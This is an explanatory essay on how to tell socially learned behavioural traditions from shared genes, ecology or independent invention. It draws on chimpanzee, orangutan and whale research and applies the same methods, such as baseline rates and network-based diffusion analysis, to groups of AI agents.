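# Detecting socially transmitted behavioural traditions among AI agents

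## What counts as a tradition, and what else can make agents behave alike

A behavioural tradition is a habit that the members of a group share because they learned it from one another. Researchers have gathered evidence of traditions in animals for about seventy years, and they have long argued over how to tell a tradition from a habit that animals share for some other reason. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with little human supervision. These agents often work in groups whose members can read one another's messages.

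In an invented example, a company runs two groups of twenty agents on software work. All the agents in one group write "the kettle is on" when they start a long test, and none in the other group do. Perhaps one agent coined the phrase and the rest picked it up from its messages, in which case the group may have a tradition. But someone may have put the phrase into that group's instructions, or the group may run on a different AI model that produces the phrase unprompted. The agents' messages could look much the same in all three cases.

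### Social learning and tradition

*The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (Whiten and Rutz, 2025) uses a definition from the biologists Kevin Laland and William Hoppitt, in which cultures are behaviour patterns that are typical of a group, are shared by its members and "rely on socially learned and transmitted information". Many researchers define a tradition the same way. Others treat a culture as a whole array of traditions, in areas such as food, migration and calls. Social learning is learning from others, and asocial learning is learning through one's own efforts, as when an animal works out alone how to open a nut.

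A tradition requires social learning, because without it the similarity between group members comes from something else. But much social learning never becomes a tradition. An agent that reads a colleague's note about a broken server and sends its jobs elsewhere has learned socially, but what it learned is no longer useful when the server is working again an hour later. Whiten and Rutz give a similar example in which one animal learns from another about food that will soon be gone.

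Social learning can also stop after one step. In the usual experiment, only some of the animals watch a trained demonstrator, and the researchers compare how many in each group acquire the behaviour. (The animal literature calls the demonstrator a "model", which is unrelated to the AI term.) A difference between the groups shows social learning, but to show transmission, the researchers must also find that the behaviour spreads from the learners to other individuals.

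Persistence is another criterion. A definition by Fragaszy and Perry, quoted in *Human-introduced long-term traditions in wild redfronted lemurs?*, requires that the behaviour "persists over time" and that new practitioners acquire it "in part through socially aided learning", which allows other causes to contribute. The same paper notes that social learning is widespread, from insects to solitary reptiles, but that researchers have documented traditions in only a small subset of species. *Could non-humans have Traditional Ecological Knowledge?* classes tail walking among bottlenose dolphins off southern Australia as a fad, a behaviour that spreads but disappears within a generation or two.

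How long a behaviour must last is less obvious for agents, because an agent may exist for only an hour. Turnover in the group seems a better measure than elapsed time. If the company gradually replaces all twenty agents in the first group with newcomers that have never seen the phrase, and the newcomers pick it up from the agents still there, the phrase has outlasted the original twenty.

### Models, agents and memory

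A language model is a network of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights define the model. An agent is one running copy of a model, together with its own instructions, memory and tools, such as a web browser or a program for editing files. A company can run thousands of agents on one model at the same time.

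An agent's behaviour at any moment depends on the weights and on its context, the text it can read at that moment: its instructions, the task, its own earlier steps, and any messages from other agents. The context is limited in size, and according to *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), the model acts only on what the context contains. An agent's memory is mostly a way to put old text back into the context. Its software saves notes to a file, and the agent reads the file when it starts up or when it searches its notes.

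An agent's weights do not change when it reads. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that interaction between agents currently affects their behaviour only within the active context. An agent moved elsewhere without its notes may lose whatever it picked up from its neighbours.

Agents running on the same model are like clones with different memories. If both groups in the kettle example run on the same version of the same model, the difference between them must come from what the agents read or from chance, since models normally choose their words partly at random. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that they can't run on chimpanzees. Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that researchers can change the instructions and replay an interaction. They can also start fresh copies that have read nothing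 from the group and count how often they produce the phrase. This gives the baseline rate, which most arguments about agent traditions depend on.

To make a new model, developers first train a network on an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. This pre-training yields a base model. In post-training they refine the base model, partly by training it on chosen examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they do not (reinforcement learning). A model trained after an earlier one belongs to a later model generation, and some of its training text may come from its predecessor. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, which is text generated by software. In distillation they train a "student" model directly on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who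 fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system.

### Genes, habitat and invention, and their counterparts in AI

When two groups of animals behave differently, biologists consider three standard explanations other than tradition. The groups may differ genetically, they may live in habitats that reward different behaviour, or individuals may each have invented the behaviour for themselves. New Caledonian crows, for example, cut tools from screw pine leaves, and the designs vary from place to place. Whiten and Rutz consider it premature to call this culture, because nobody has shown that the crows learn the designs from one another. For a long time, the main way of arguing for culture in wild animals was to rule out genes and habitat, which is called the method of exclusion. Critics reply that researchers can never rule these out completely.

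Experiments can sometimes distinguish between the possible causes of similar behaviour. In one study that Whiten and Rutz describe, researchers swapped eggs between the nests of great tits and blue tits living in the same area. The young birds took on some habits of their foster parents, such as how high in the trees they foraged. They had not inherited genes from their foster parents, so genetic inheritance cannot explain those habits.

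Shared training can make AI agents behave alike, much as shared genes can in animals. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. The models had no contact with one another, yet many answers were versions of "time is a river". When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family gave exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause because developers keep their training details private, but they suggest overlapping data or training on text generated by other models. If two agents in one group had used that motto, an observer might well have concluded that one had copied the other.

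If shared training explains the kettle phrase, the two groups must run on different models, or different versions of one. A copy of the first group's model working alone should then write "the kettle is on" from its first task, and should keep writing it if the company moves it to the second group.

Agents may give similar answers partly because they were asked the same question, much as animals may behave alike because they share a habitat. Jiang and colleagues scored the similarity of answers on a numerical scale and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using answers to unrelated questions as the baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs still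 passed the threshold two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of the similarity, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection also does not apply to the identical motto, though that is a single striking example from two models of one family.

Shared circumstances are whatever the agents' tasks, instructions and tools have in common. If they explain the kettle phrase, agents in the second group should start writing it when given the first group's instructions and tools, even if each works alone. For example, the testing software might print "kettle on" at the start of every long run, in which case all twenty agents would have read the phrase without needing to get it from another agent.

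Training and circumstances can be hard to separate in practice. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and both an instruction and training contributed. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a text asking for playful language to the model's context. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as everywhere else. The word was also becoming more common without the Nerdy text, because OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them when training the model for that personality, and the habit spread to other responses. GPT-5.5, which never launched with a Nerdy setting, used the word more than its predecessor did. The training reward and the instruction made the word common across a vast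 number of running copies without any copy having to interact with another.

In the AI case, independent invention still means that each agent hits on the behaviour alone, usually because it is the obvious thing to do. Suppose every agent in both groups coins the kettle phrase independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that all twenty agents in the first group do so and all twenty in the second do not is *p*²⁰(1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance is highest when *p* is one half, where it is about one in a trillion. Invention alone does not explain such a clean split, whatever the baseline rate, so something must differ between the groups.

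Real splits are messier. If twelve agents in one group used the phrase and three in the other, luck would produce a division at least that lopsided about 0.8% of the time. An observer who had searched the messages for a thousand phrases of similar frequency should therefore expect to find around eight such splits by chance. With no second group for comparison, the interpretation depends entirely on the baseline rate. If a solitary copy writes the phrase 95% of the time, all the agents will use it in more than a third of groups of twenty, even without any learning.

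In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) measured something close to a baseline in agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki. Agents whose page showed only the lower-case "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the agents' own habit. The corresponding figures were lower for names coined on the wiki, and the researchers argue that an agent cannot produce a newly coined form without having seen it. That claim is a bit strong, since one of their coined forms is "R4" for the fourth round of a task, an abbreviation that an agent could easily reach alone. Still, the less likely an agent working alone is to produce a form, the stronger the evidence of contact when that form appears in a group.

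Human direction is another rival explanation, and it has no real equivalent among wild animals. A person can privately tell an agent what to write, or write it in the agent's name, and leave no visible sign. This was a serious problem on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion, but a security flaw allowed people to post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect human direction from the timing of posts. The agents' software activated them on a schedule, every four hours or longer, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to analyse looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six phenomena that drew wide attention began with a clearly autonomous account.

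Timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable server also causes uneven gaps, and Li found no association between an account's rhythm and whether its posts were promotional or scripted. The best support for the measure is that accounts with irregular rhythms dominated the first hours of posting after a 44-hour shutdown of the site. In the kettle example, if the cause is covert instruction, the phrase should first appear in something a person typed and fade when that person stops typing it. A company with complete records can check this in minutes, but an outsider reading a public forum usually cannot.

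If the kettle phrase is a tradition, an agent's use of it should depend on whether the agent has read it before. A fresh copy of the same model, placed in the first group with the same instructions and tools, should take up the phrase after reading the others' messages. If those messages are hidden, it should write the phrase no more often than the baseline rate. This test follows the same logic as the egg-swapping experiment, but with much better control over the environment. The causes can also work together. For example, a model whose training makes kettle metaphors likely might need to see the phrase only once to adopt it.

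### Through the context or through the weights

A behaviour can pass from one AI system to another by two routes. One is the context channel, in which an agent reads what another agent wrote. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of it in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five agents running on the same model worked in private workspaces, and in some runs they also shared a message board. Agents saw posts only if they used a tool to read the board, and the researchers recorded whether they did. Because all five agents had the same weights, anything an agent got from its peers had to arrive as text.

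The context channel can outlast the agents that use it. The wiki agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied kept nothing once their run ended, but their pages remained and later agents read them.

In the weights channel, developers train a model on text that another model produced. They do this deliberately in distillation, but it can also happen as a by-product, as with the goblins. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It describes a loop in which training rewards a verbal tic, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs become training examples that strengthen the tic.

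The two channels leave different traces. If the company trains its next model on the first group's messages, any agent running on that model may write "the kettle is on" in its first message, before reading anything from another agent. A fresh copy tested alone would show a high baseline rate. An investigator who ran only that test would correctly attribute the phrase to shared training, but would miss that agents had originally learned it from one another. Discovering that history requires a record of the training data, which developers seldom publish.

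It is also unclear whether this second route should be called social learning. Nightingale, Laland and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Spatial NBDA for Diffusion Data with Home-Base Coordinates*, use a common definition of social learning: learning that is helped by observing or interacting with another individual "or its products". Biologists included products because animals do learn from the discarded tools and half-eaten food that others leave behind. A model's output is also a product, and training is a kind of learning, so on a plain reading a model trained on another model's text has learned socially. But the same reading covers pre-training on human writing, which would make nearly everything a language model does socially learned, and the term would then distinguish very little. It would also mean treating training as the counterpart of genes when it explains a likeness away, but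 as the means of transmission when it carries a habit to the next generation. Whether training on model output is closer to inheritance or to learning remains in dispute.

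## Chimpanzee customs and the method of exclusion

Chimpanzees were the first wild animals that biologists studied on a large scale using the method of exclusion. By the late 1990s, several teams had each watched a community of wild chimpanzees for 8 to 38 years and noticed that tools, courtship and grooming differed from place to place. In *Cultures in chimpanzees* (1999), Andrew Whiten, Jane Goodall and seven other researchers combined 151 years of observations from seven communities to find out which of these differences might be traditions.

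They did not rely on published papers, which often leave out how common a habit is and seldom mention that a habit is missing. Instead, Whiten and Christophe Boesch drew up a list of candidates, the directors of the field projects added behaviours they had never published, and the group agreed on definitions for 65. Each director then gave every behaviour one of six codes:

- *Customary*: all or most able-bodied members of at least one age and sex class do it, such as the adult males.
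- *Habitual*: several individuals have done it repeatedly.
- *Present*: observers have clearly seen it, but it is neither customary nor habitual.
- *Absent*: nobody has recorded it, and there is no apparent ecological reason.
- *Ecological explanation*: it is missing for a local reason, for example because the right tree does not grow there.
- *Unknown*: nobody has recorded it, but observers may not have had the chance.

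To count as a cultural variant, a behaviour had to be customary or habitual in at least one community and absent from at least one other. Twenty-six of the 65 behaviours were excluded. Seven were found in every community, such as soaking up water with a wad of leaves, and sixteen were not habitual anywhere. Only three were excluded because ecology could explain their absence: scooping algae from water, sleeping in nests on the ground, and propping up a stone anvil with a smaller stone. Chimpanzees do not scoop algae where algae are rare, for instance, and they avoid sleeping on the ground where predators are a danger. That left 39 variants, and each community had its own combination of them.

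The survey excluded only three of 65 behaviours on ecological grounds, which looks suspiciously low. *Charting Cultural Variation in Chimpanzees* (Whiten, Goodall and colleagues, 2001), a longer account of the survey, says that experienced field researchers had probably left out the obvious cases before proposing behaviours for the list. It also cautions against taking the number 39 too literally, since the count depends on how finely one divides behaviour. Nut-cracking accounts for five of the 39 because the list divides it by hammer and anvil material, while dipping a stick for honey and dipping a stick for water count as one behaviour.

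In 2003, Carel van Schaik and colleagues applied the same method to six orangutan populations on Borneo and Sumatra and identified 24 candidate variants, as Laland and Janik (2006) recount in *The animal cultures debate*. Some populations make "dolls" from bundles of leaves, and others blow raspberries at bedtime.

### Nut-cracking, step by step

A chimpanzee cracks a nut by placing it on a hard surface (the anvil) and hitting it with a stone or a piece of wood (the hammer). *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* describes this as one of the most complex kinds of tool use in wild chimpanzees, because the animal has to do both steps in order. Of the communities compared here, Bossou and Taï are in West Africa and the others are in East Africa. The directors coded nut-cracking with a stone hammer and stone anvil, along with three other habits, as follows.

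| Behaviour | Bossou | Taï | Gombe | Mahale M | Mahale K | Kibale | Budongo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking nuts, stone on stone | customary | customary | absent | absent | absent | ecology suspected | ecology |
| Dipping for ants, wiping them off by hand | present | absent | customary | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Dipping for ants, straight to the mouth | customary | customary | present | absent | absent | absent | absent |
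| Clasping hands overhead while grooming | absent | habitual | absent | customary | customary | customary | absent |

Each site's director judged whether the local ecology could explain a behaviour's absence. Kibale has one kind of nut that chimpanzees elsewhere might crack, but its seed is small and may not be worth cracking, so the director marked the judgement as uncertain. Gombe has oil palm nuts and usable stones, but nobody has seen a chimpanzee crack a nut there. A single contrast like the one between Taï and Gombe was enough for the behaviour to pass.

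Nut-cracking also received a more careful ecological check than most other behaviours on the list. Two field studies, published in 1994 and 1997, examined nuts and possible hammers in regions where chimpanzees do not crack nuts. According to Whiten and colleagues, both confirmed that suitable nuts and tools were available and that the tools worked. For most other behaviours, the survey relied on the directors' judgement. This judgement was sometimes easy, since leaves and twigs are available to any chimpanzee. But six other kinds of tool use entered the final list even though at least one director had doubts about the ecology.

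The last step was to rule out genes. Nut-cracking stops abruptly at the Sassandra-N'Zo river in Ivory Coast, although chimpanzees of the same western subspecies live on both sides. Whiten and colleagues (1999) concluded that chimpanzees transmit the habit culturally, not genetically. That seems too quick, because a river that stops a habit from spreading presumably also stops chimpanzees from crossing. The two populations may therefore differ genetically even though they belong to one subspecies.

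### Counting too much and too little

Ant-dipping passed every step of the method of exclusion but may still have an ecological cause. At Gombe, a chimpanzee holds a long wand among swarming ants and wipes off a ball of them with its free hand. At Taï and Bossou, chimpanzees usually hold a short stick in one hand and bring a few ants at a time directly to the mouth. The 1999 survey counted these as two cultural variants and stated that it was hard to see how chimpanzees could maintain such different techniques without imitating one another. But three years later, Humle and Matsuzawa reported that chimpanzees within a single population used different methods for different kinds of ant. Laland and Janik suggest that each chimpanzee might learn alone, settling on whichever technique gets it the fewest bites. They accept that the finding does not rule out a tradition, but it makes an ecological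 explanation plausible again.

They had similar worries about genes. A third of the chimpanzee variants occurred in only one of the two subspecies in the survey. The orangutan study compared two separate species, and half of its variants occurred in only one of them. Even a technique for fishing for ants could be inherited, since New Caledonian crows and woodpecker finches develop impressive tool use when people raise them with no chance to learn it from others. Genes can also affect what an animal learns easily. Rhesus macaques, for example, learn to fear snakes by watching other macaques, but they do not readily learn to fear other objects.

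The method can also miss real traditions, because animals often learn useful habits from one another, and useful habits tend to suit the local environment. Suppose young chimpanzees learn from their mothers to eat a certain fruit wherever it grows. A researcher using the method of exclusion would attribute the difference between places to the fruit. Leaf-sponging may well be socially learned in every community, as Whiten and colleagues acknowledge, but a comparison between communities cannot detect a tradition that they all have. Carel van Schaik later conceded that the method leaves out any behaviour that perfectly tracks ecology or genetic boundaries, and so cannot measure the size of a species' cultural repertoire.

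The underlying logical problem is that researchers can never rule out every other cause. Laland and Janik point out that researchers can check only a small fraction of the ecological and genetic variables that might matter. Taken strictly, this objection would apply to a lot of field science, so how much it matters depends on how many plausible causes remain unmeasured. Many were unmeasured in the 1999 survey, whose only genetic information was each community's subspecies.

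Laland and Janik would rather ask how much of the variation in a behaviour comes from each of genes, ecology and social learning, since most behaviours probably involve all three. They also recommend moving animals between populations, which can rule out genes, as swapping eggs between nests did. It can also test the role of ecology. If researchers replace a whole population and the newcomers end up behaving as their predecessors did, the local ecology probably explains the behaviour. Such experiments on the bluehead wrasse, a reef fish, showed that its mating sites are hard to predict from the local ecology and appear to be traditions. Moving whole communities of apes would be impractical and unethical.

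### Behaviour that tracks genes

Langergraber, Boesch and colleagues (2010) tested the genetic explanation in *Genetic and 'cultural' similarity in wild chimpanzees* by comparing nine groups, three from the western subspecies and six from the eastern. According to National Geographic's *The genetic side to chimpanzee culture*, the sample was almost 250 animals and 39 behaviours, and the genetic data came from mitochondrial DNA. Groups that were further apart genetically also differed more in behaviour, with a strong correlation between the two. Only a very small number of behaviours varied between genetically similar groups. The behaviours that varied with genetic distance showed no obvious pattern of the kind one might expect if, say, gestures were inherited and tool use was learned.

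The correlation does not show that genes cause the differences. Chimpanzees inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, and females move between groups. The primatologist Frans de Waal told National Geographic that migrating females could spread habits to new groups, which would produce the same correlation through learning. A similar study of humans would probably also find a correlation between genes and customs such as using chopsticks, even though people learn them. Langergraber answered that genes could act indirectly. Chimpanzees in some groups might be more dexterous, or like the taste of ants more, and so be more inclined to fish for them.

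Lycett, Collard and McGrew (2011) argued in *Correlations between genetic and behavioural dissimilarities in wild chimpanzees* that the correlation does not undermine the case for culture. Langergraber and Vigilant (2011) replied with *Genetic differences cannot be excluded from generating behavioural differences among chimpanzee groups*. Both claims can be true, because one would expect the correlation whether or not chimpanzees have cultures. A method that depends on excluding genes therefore needs more evidence.

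### What neighbours can show

Defenders of the chimpanzee survey could point out from the start that ecology is unlikely to explain social customs such as the grooming handclasp, in which two chimpanzees clasp hands overhead and groom each other with their free hands. Chimpanzees could do this anywhere, yet it is customary at Mahale but absent at Gombe, both in Tanzania, and customary at Kibale but absent at Budongo, both in Uganda. The same subspecies lives at all four sites. Whiten and colleagues were less confident about habits that resemble ordinary displays, such as throwing large rocks into streams or the slow charging display that some males perform when rain starts. An inherited tendency is easier to imagine for these habits.

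Later researchers reduced the number of rival explanations by comparing neighbouring communities. Koops, Schöning and colleagues (2015), in *Cultural differences in ant-dipping tool length between neighbouring chimpanzee communities at Kalinzu*, did this for ant-dipping in Uganda. They chose neighbours from one population because the method of exclusion cannot rule out genes and ecology when groups live far apart, and because the length of ant-dipping tools is known to vary with the species of ant. They found that the two communities' tools differed in length and attributed the difference to culture. Pascual-Garrido (2019), in *Cultural variation between neighbouring communities of chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania*, compared the termite-fishing tools of two communities. The communities had the same plants available but chose different materials. Both studies are much better evidence of local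 customs than a comparison between Guinea and Tanzania can be, though the differences they found are much smaller than whether chimpanzees crack nuts at all.

Other teams measured the environment directly. Whiten and Rutz describe a 2020 study in which Boesch and colleagues found that chimpanzees at six Central African sites used different combinations of techniques, postures and tools to fish for termites underground. The depth and structure of the nests did not explain the differences. Similarities between nearby communities can still be hard to explain, however. *Patterns of Technical Variation in Chimpanzee Termite Fishing Behavior* reports similar techniques in three communities fairly close to one another in southern Cameroon and northern Gabon, and leaves open whether the similarity comes from shared genes, a shared environment or social transmission.

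A useless habit avoids much of this difficulty. At the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, van Leeuwen, Cronin and Haun watched chimpanzees put a stiff blade of grass in one ear and leave it there while they did other things. *A group-specific arbitrary tradition in chimpanzees* (2014) reports that 8 of the 12 members of one group did this over a year, while observers saw it only once among 82 chimpanzees in three neighbouring groups. If every chimpanzee had a one in 82 chance of starting the habit alone, at least eight members of a group of twelve would do so about once in four trillion tries. The researchers presumably noticed this group because of the grass, but even a search through many groups and habits couldn't plausibly account for odds this low. So something differed between the groups, and it's hard to think of anything in the environment that would lead chimpanzees to put grass in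 their ears.

### The zone of latent solutions

Even if genes and ecology were ruled out, individual invention would remain a possible explanation. The psychologist Claudio Tennie and colleagues have developed this objection into a general account of ape behaviour. They use the term "zone of latent solutions" for the range of skills that each member of a species can invent on its own under the right conditions. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) explain and then test this idea in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*.

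The account distinguishes kinds of information that an ape may pick up from others. By watching a neighbour crack nuts, a young chimpanzee could learn where nuts are (know-where), or that nuts contain food and stones are worth handling (know-what). Tennie and colleagues accept that apes learn such things socially, but doubt that they copy the actions themselves (know-how). On their view, the young chimpanzee spends more time around nuts and stones because others do, and eventually works out the technique for itself. Other chimpanzees therefore affect how many individuals crack nuts, but not the technique they use.

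The main evidence for Tennie's account is that captive apes have invented some supposedly cultural skills without a demonstrator. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list nut-cracking and algae-scooping in chimpanzees and a way of eating nettles in gorillas. Great apes have also failed to copy arbitrary human gestures in experiments. The best-known kind of evidence against the account is that groups shown different ways of opening the same food box keep to different ways of opening it. Tennie and others who defend the account reply that apes without a demonstrator typically invent both ways, so neither group needed to copy know-how.

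This view is compatible with apes having traditions. If a habit persists in a group because its members draw one another's attention to the materials, social learning has contributed to it, which is enough to meet many definitions of a tradition. Van Schaik, who led the orangutan survey, also co-authored a 2020 paper on the zone of latent solutions. The dispute is over whether the form of a behaviour passes between animals. This matters because a species that can only reinvent behaviours would struggle to accumulate skills that no individual could invent alone.

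### Could they have invented it?

To test this account, researchers need to know what chimpanzees do without a demonstrator. In 2022 Kathelijne Koops and colleagues reported an experiment on wild chimpanzees who did not crack nuts, although some neighbouring groups did. The researchers supplied nuts, stones and some nuts that were already open. Over more than a year, as van Leeuwen and colleagues summarise it, roughly 20 chimpanzees made about 100 visits to the two experimental sites, and none cracked a nut. Koops and colleagues concluded that cracking requires know-how copying and may be a product of cumulative culture.

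Tennie and Josep Call objected that many of the chimpanzees may not have wanted to crack nuts, or even to eat the open ones. They also argued that testing a skill with a sensitive learning period requires subjects of the right age. Young chimpanzees at Bossou begin to crack oil palm nuts at between three and a half and six years old, according to *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*, and even in communities that crack nuts, some individuals never learn. An adult's failure may therefore be weak evidence of what a youngster could have invented. The sample is also small for a negative result. If 20 animals all fail, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on each animal's chance of success is still 14%. Even a low chance matters, because one inventor is enough to start the behaviour in a community.

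Experiments with captive chimpanzees have not settled the question. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* (2020) reports that none of its subjects cracked nuts with tools. It also discusses Mawa, a chimpanzee in an earlier experiment who cracked nuts seemingly without copying anyone, though the earlier researchers assumed from its speed that it had cracked nuts before. Reports of nut-cracking in Cameroon, far from the West African populations, would suggest a second, independent invention, but they rest on sounds and recovered tools, and the tools may have belonged to people.

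Van Leeuwen and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems, using a box that worked rather like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball into a hole, and push the drawer back to get a few peanuts. The researchers set up one box for each of two groups at Chimfunshi, 66 chimpanzees in all, with about 75 balls left nearby. No chimpanzee solved it in three months.

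The chimpanzees did not seem to lack motivation. They tried often, and in the first week each group broke the lid off its box and ate the peanuts inside. Many of the recordings were lost to theft at the university, so the evidence for hundreds of attempts is the researchers' own observation, but a successful attempt would have left a ball inside the box. The boxes stayed in the enclosures for another eight months, with only irregular checks, and still no ball was found in either.

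Next, the researchers trained one adult female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight sessions of about twenty minutes. Over the following two months they ran 39 two-hour sessions in each group with the trained female present. Fourteen of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after watching at least nine successful operations from within a metre and a half. But watching did not guarantee learning. Rachel learned after nine observations and solved the task 926 times, while Renate, in the same group, watched 406 times and never solved it.

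If all 66 animals fail, the chance of individual success could still plausibly be as high as about 4.4%, at the 95% level. Even at that rate, fourteen or more successes among 64 animals would occur by luck less than once in a million experiments. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also used network-based diffusion analysis, which tests whether a behaviour spreads along the ties between individuals, and found that chimpanzees learned faster the more solutions they had watched. That analysis alone gave an imprecise estimate of the share of learning that was social, ranging from 18.5% to 100%. The complete failure in the first phase makes the evidence for social learning much stronger.

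The comparison is imperfect because the presence of a demonstrator wasn't the only change between the phases. At first the box stood out in the enclosure and dispensed peanuts automatically. Later it hung on the mesh of the indoor building, and a person supplied the peanuts by hand. A third group with the new arrangement but no trained female would have shown whether these changes mattered. Still, moving the box is unlikely to explain why fourteen chimpanzees learned to put a ball in the drawer.

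It is less clear what the chimpanzees learned from each other. Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can copy know-how, but they also say that follow-up studies must determine whether these chimpanzees did so or used simpler information, such as which objects matter. An ape that has learned that balls and drawers go together has a much easier problem left to solve alone. The experiment shows that chimpanzees can acquire socially what they had failed to invent, which weakens the strong version of Tennie's account but does not quite refute it. The experiment also does not show how any wild community acquired its customs. Laland and Janik had already cautioned that captive experiments give only circumstantial support for the claim that a natural behaviour is cultural.

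### Exclusion among copies of one model

The genetic objection does not apply when two groups of AI agents run on the same version of the same model and only one group has a habit. There are also far fewer other possible causes than for wild chimpanzees, and an investigator with complete logs can compare all the text each group read.

But once the investigator has matched the groups' instructions and tools, any remaining difference comes from the agents' messages, though not necessarily from copying. An agent that writes in a chatty, domestic style might lead each of its neighbours to produce "the kettle is on" without having seen the phrase. This is the zone of latent solutions again, a more serious problem for agents than for chimpanzees because every copy of a model has the same zone. The investigator would have to check whether the agents had read that particular phrase or only something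 that made it likely.

Exclusion would also undercount traditions among agents, perhaps badly. If agents pass on a useful trick for a certain kind of task, the trick will appear wherever that task does, and researchers using exclusion will attribute it to the task instead of to social transmission. The method works best on habits with no practical benefit, like the chimpanzee custom of wearing grass in the ear, and companies may care least about those habits.

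Researchers can measure individual invention much more precisely in agents than in chimpanzees. If none of 66 chimpanzees invents a behaviour, the chance of invention could still be as high as 4.4%, but if none of 10,000 fresh copies of a model produces it, that limit falls to about 0.03%. However, the copies must have a fair opportunity to invent the behaviour, as Tennie and Call argued about the nut-cracking experiment. For example, an agent may coin a phrase three hours into a failing job, when its context is full of error messages. If 10,000 copies each started with an empty context and one short task, they might all fail to produce the phrase, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that no agent could invent it alone.

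## Humpback whales and dolphins: does a behaviour follow social ties?

The chimpanzee surveys compared groups whose habits had settled long before anyone studied them. Researchers who catch a new habit early can also record the order in which individuals take it up. Biologists call the spread of a behaviour through a group its diffusion, whatever the cause, and for a while they hoped to recognise social learning from the shape of a graph of this spread over time.

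### The S-shaped curve

The graph, called a diffusion curve, plots the number of individuals that have acquired a behaviour against time. Whiten and Rutz recount that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman proposed that inventions nearly always spread along an S-shaped curve. The curve rises slowly at first because there are few individuals to learn from, steepens as their number grows, and flattens when few are left to learn. They assumed that the curve would be a straight line if animals learned alone. Researchers later used diffusion curves to examine 21 possible primate traditions.

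The method can produce false positives and false negatives. Suppose most animals need about a hundred hours of practice to learn a trick, while a few need less and a few need more. The number that have learned it will rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, producing an S-shaped curve without any social learning. Whalen and Hoppitt (2016), in *Bayesian Model Selection with Network Based Diffusion Analysis*, mention differences in learning speed as one cause of such curves. Conversely, if calves learn a behaviour only from their mothers, its spread depends on how many calves are born to mothers that have it, and the curve may never steepen noticeably.

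The kettle phrase could create the same false impression. If the company adds the phrase to the instructions of three agents on Monday, twelve on Tuesday and five on Wednesday, the cumulative number of agents using it will follow an S-shaped curve, although no agent has read another's messages. Whiten and Rutz report broad agreement that the shape of the curve does not reliably indicate social transmission.

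### From ties to a likelihood

Franz and Nunn suggested a test that uses more information. If animals learn a behaviour from one another, those with strong ties to individuals that already have it should tend to acquire it sooner than those with weak ties. Network-based diffusion analysis (NBDA), which van Leeuwen and colleagues used to study the chimpanzees at Chimfunshi, is based on this idea. William Hoppitt and colleagues developed NBDA into its present form.

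Take a whale *i* that has not yet used a new feeding technique. It may work out the technique alone, and λ₀(*t*) is the rate at which this happens at time *t*, the baseline rate. It may also learn from any whale *j* that already uses the technique. NBDA assumes that each such "informed" whale adds to the rate in proportion to its tie with whale *i*, written *aᵢⱼ*. The tie might be the fraction of sightings in which observers saw the two together. A tie of 1 to one informed whale adds *s* times the baseline rate. Adding everything up gives

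λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × [1 + *s* × Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ* *zⱼ*(*t*)]

where *zⱼ*(*t*) is 1 if whale *j* is informed at time *t* and 0 if it is not, so the sum includes only ties to informed whales. If *s* = 0, ties make no difference and there is no social transmission.

The 1 inside the brackets allows any whale to invent the technique at any time, so researchers do not need to trace it back to a single inventor. Nightingale and colleagues point out that in a population of 10,000 where 95% of individuals learned a behaviour socially, there would still be 500 inventors to find.

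Suppose that *s* is 2 and one whale already uses the technique. Three naive whales, A, B and C, have ties of 0.5, 0 and 0.1 to that whale.

| Whale | Tie to the informed whale | Relative rate | Chance of being next | Chance if *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 48% | 33% |
| B | 0 | 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 24% | 33% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 29% | 33% |

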